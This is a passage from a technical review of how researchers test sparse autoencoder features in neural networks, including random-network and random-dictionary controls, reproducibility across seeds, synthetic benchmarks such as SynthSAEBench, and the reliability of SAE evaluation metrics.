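Grandien and colleagues also linked latents by how similar their activations were, which let them build a graph for the MP-SAE. Parents were active on only 12% of their children's inputs, and only 3% of children were more specific than their parents. But when a parent and child were both active, the parent was at least as strong 94% of the time, so reporting only this dominance score would wrongly make the graph look like an excellent hierarchy.

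To check whether their scores were meaningful, the researchers applied them to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images whose categories people have arranged into a hierarchy. The child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links between them. This supports the measure of specificity, at least for categories that people have defined. It doesn't validate the scores for activation strength, because an image either belongs to an ImageNet category or doesn't.

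Using embeddings in place of human judgement also has a drawback. If CLIP places pictures of swimming pools near pictures of billiard tables, a latent that responds to both can look coherent. The scores then describe how the embeddings are arranged, which may interest a researcher studying CLIP, but they do not show that a person would find the category useful. Grandien and colleagues recommend human inspection alongside the scores.

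The study's random baselines apply only to the scores, not to the number of links. Building the same graph from a network with random weights could show how many links arise without learning. The study also covers only images, where all parts of a scene are present at once. In a language model, a latent for "physics text" may be active over many words while one for "comma" is active on a single word, so the proportions of deep, shallow and inconsistent hierarchies could be quite different.

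### Networks that have learned nothing

A language model with random weights still maps every comma to the same input vector, and its layers don't necessarily erase the difference between commas and other tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a clear "comma" latent even though the network has learned nothing about commas.

Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a copy with shuffled weights, and automated interpretability scores distinguished the two well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, the model with its weights replaced by noise of the same average size, and the model with everything except its token vectors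 replaced by such noise. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE. The language model then had to use each description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, it did about as well with latents from random networks as with latents from trained ones. With the last control, it did little better than chance. Trained and random networks were easier to tell apart in smaller models, which fits the earlier result for one layer.

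Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers. In random networks, most latents stayed specific to one token or a few.

This control therefore tests broad latents more severely than specific ones. A "comma" latent is weak evidence of learning, because a random network can produce one. If the token vectors are also random, the vectors for commas and semicolons have nothing in common, so a latent that fires on every punctuation mark would be hard to explain without training. Keeping the trained token vectors makes the control stricter, since they may already place punctuation marks close together. Heap and colleagues did not look for parent and child latents, so their results don't show how many trees a random network would produce.

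### Dictionaries with random directions

Another control keeps the trained network but randomises the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs that stayed close to their random starting directions did nearly as well as ordinary ones on reconstruction and interpretability. In sparse probing, which identifies concepts such as sentiment or programming language from single latents, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. In causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

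The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent activations for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there. Claims about features need this kind of causal evidence, so the near-tie is a serious reason for caution.

The SAEs differed more clearly under stricter controls. When the decoder directions were entirely random and only the encoder was trained, the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the encoder was fixed at random values and only the decoder and thresholds were trained, the SAE explained 60% of the variance and had an editing score of 0.63. Learned directions therefore improve reconstruction and editing.

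Sparse probing was less affected. At an L0 of 225, an SAE with entirely random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because, in a dictionary of over 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. The same reasoning applies to searching for trees, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. A researcher who finds an attractive tree in a trained dictionary could run the same search on a random one and compare the best results from each.

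### Agreement between training runs

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a latent reflects the network, it would ideally appear again with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

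The share of latents with a counterpart depends on the dictionary. A post by EleutherAI reports about 53% in another comparison, with more agreement in narrower dictionaries. Many of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable, so being interpretable doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear again.

A whole tree is less likely to reappear in another run than a single latent. If each latent had an independent 30% chance of reappearing, a parent and four children would all reappear in about one run in 400. That estimate is probably too low, because some latents are much more stable than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated each latent's chance of reappearing separately. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually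 and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

This suggests that specific features may be less reproducible than broad ones, although frequency is only a rough guide to breadth. On artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs could recover a multidimensional feature as a whole but divide it into different latents in each run. Two runs might similarly learn the same punctuation direction and the same space of differences between marks, but divide that space differently. Matching latents one by one would miss this similarity, so comparing the spaces that groups of latents span may be fairer.

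In the study of image hierarchies, the number of linked latents hardly changed between seeds (2,120 ± 42 for the TopK SAE). But similar totals don't show that the same parents had the same children across seeds. Good performance doesn't show this either, because *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

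### Board games and artificial trees

Researchers can check a dictionary directly if they know which properties it should find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. The chess model, trained on 16 million human games, predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe can recover the positions of the pieces from its activations.

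In chess, a program can exactly label both broad and specific properties of a position, such as "white piece on e4" and its child, "white knight on e4". The difference between trained and random networks is also larger here. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A likely reason is that a single move does not reveal the whole position, so the network has to compute it. This makes board games a better test of learned features than properties that can be read from single words. But the network may not have a separate feature for every true statement about the board.

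With artificial data, the researcher also decides what the features are and how they combine. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with up to four children per feature. A child can occur only with its parent, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Each activation vector is the sum of the features present plus a constant. The data are therefore exactly compositional and mix broad and specific features, which also have additional correlations and differ in frequency.

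The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They then matched each latent to a known feature and calculated its F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Probes given the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so the information was available in the activations. As in the first-letter task, a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision.

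The MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the features overlapped more, it explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This supports the doubts about its good reconstruction on real activations.

No SAE fully recovered the benchmark's features, even though they added exactly and formed perfect trees, so a messy hierarchy in a language model's dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks one. The benchmark cannot show that a real network has such trees, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built them into it. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of hierarchy or degree of overlap between features. They also score dictionaries by matching latents to features one at a time, so a dictionary could score well without the correct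 links between parents and children.

### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Artificial data can also show whether the usual SAE tests measure what they should. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and compared their test scores with how well the SAEs matched the known features. He also included several damaged dictionaries and a perfect one, which had the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features.

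Sparse probing scores tracked the quality of the dictionaries reasonably well but could not separate good ones from better ones. With sixteen latents per probe, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, yet the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' latent directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore detect a feature almost perfectly even when the latent direction contains much besides that feature.

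Two tests of how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept did badly. One, spurious correlation removal, ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Both tests could also give an SAE worse scores as its training on a real language model continued. Chanin recommends dropping them, so earlier claims that relied on these tests need checking by other means.

The remaining tests are noisy. Repeated runs of sparse probing with one latent on the same SAE varied so much that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between their ordinary and nearly random dictionaries, so this near-tie may reflect noise in the test as much as similarity between the dictionaries.

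Small differences between hierarchical designs are also uncertain. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. Differences between the variants were distinguishable from random variation on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. He did not audit the measure of absorption, on which the reported gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs was much larger.

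### Claims and the tests they need

Evidence for one claim about broad and specific features may not support the others. Latents may be clear and reproducible but not combine additively, and even if they do, the network may not use the broad part. The table gives a test for each claim, the comparison the test needs, and a result that would refute the claim.

| Claim | Test | Control | What would refute it | Tests so far |
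|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and specific features are separate | Look for the same broad and specific directions in SAEs with different seeds and widths | A random network and a random dictionary | The directions do not reappear, or the controls produce them equally well | Run for latents in general: seeds by Paulo and Belrose on Llama 3 8B and other models, random networks by Heap and colleagues on Pythia, random dictionaries by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Not run for parent-child pairs |
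| They add | Predict the vector for a combination that was left out from its parts | A local code with the same number of combinations | The prediction is no better than for the local code | Partly run: additive structure by Uselis and colleagues in image models, new combinations by El Harzli and colleagues in Stable Diffusion. Not run for punctuation and commas |
| Parents fire with their children | Measure implication and correlation on new inputs, and the absorption rate where labels exist | Random families, and unrelated parents that fire equally often | Parents are silent on known instances of the child, or weaken as the child grows stronger | Run by Grandien and colleagues on three image models and by Chanin and colleagues on first letters in three families of language model. Both found failures |
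| Together they cover the data | Measure joint coverage on unselected inputs and the variance that each kind adds | Shuffled activations and a random dictionary | Few inputs have both kinds, or one kind adds nothing to the other | Not run on a language model. Existing figures are for whole dictionaries |
| The network uses them | Replace the broad part and check that the answer changes while specific knowledge stays the same | A random direction of equal size, and the broad direction reversed | The change has no effect, or a random direction does as well | Partly run: parent directions by Sakata and colleagues in Llama and Qwen3, word families by Zhang and colleagues. Neither tested whether specific knowledge survives |
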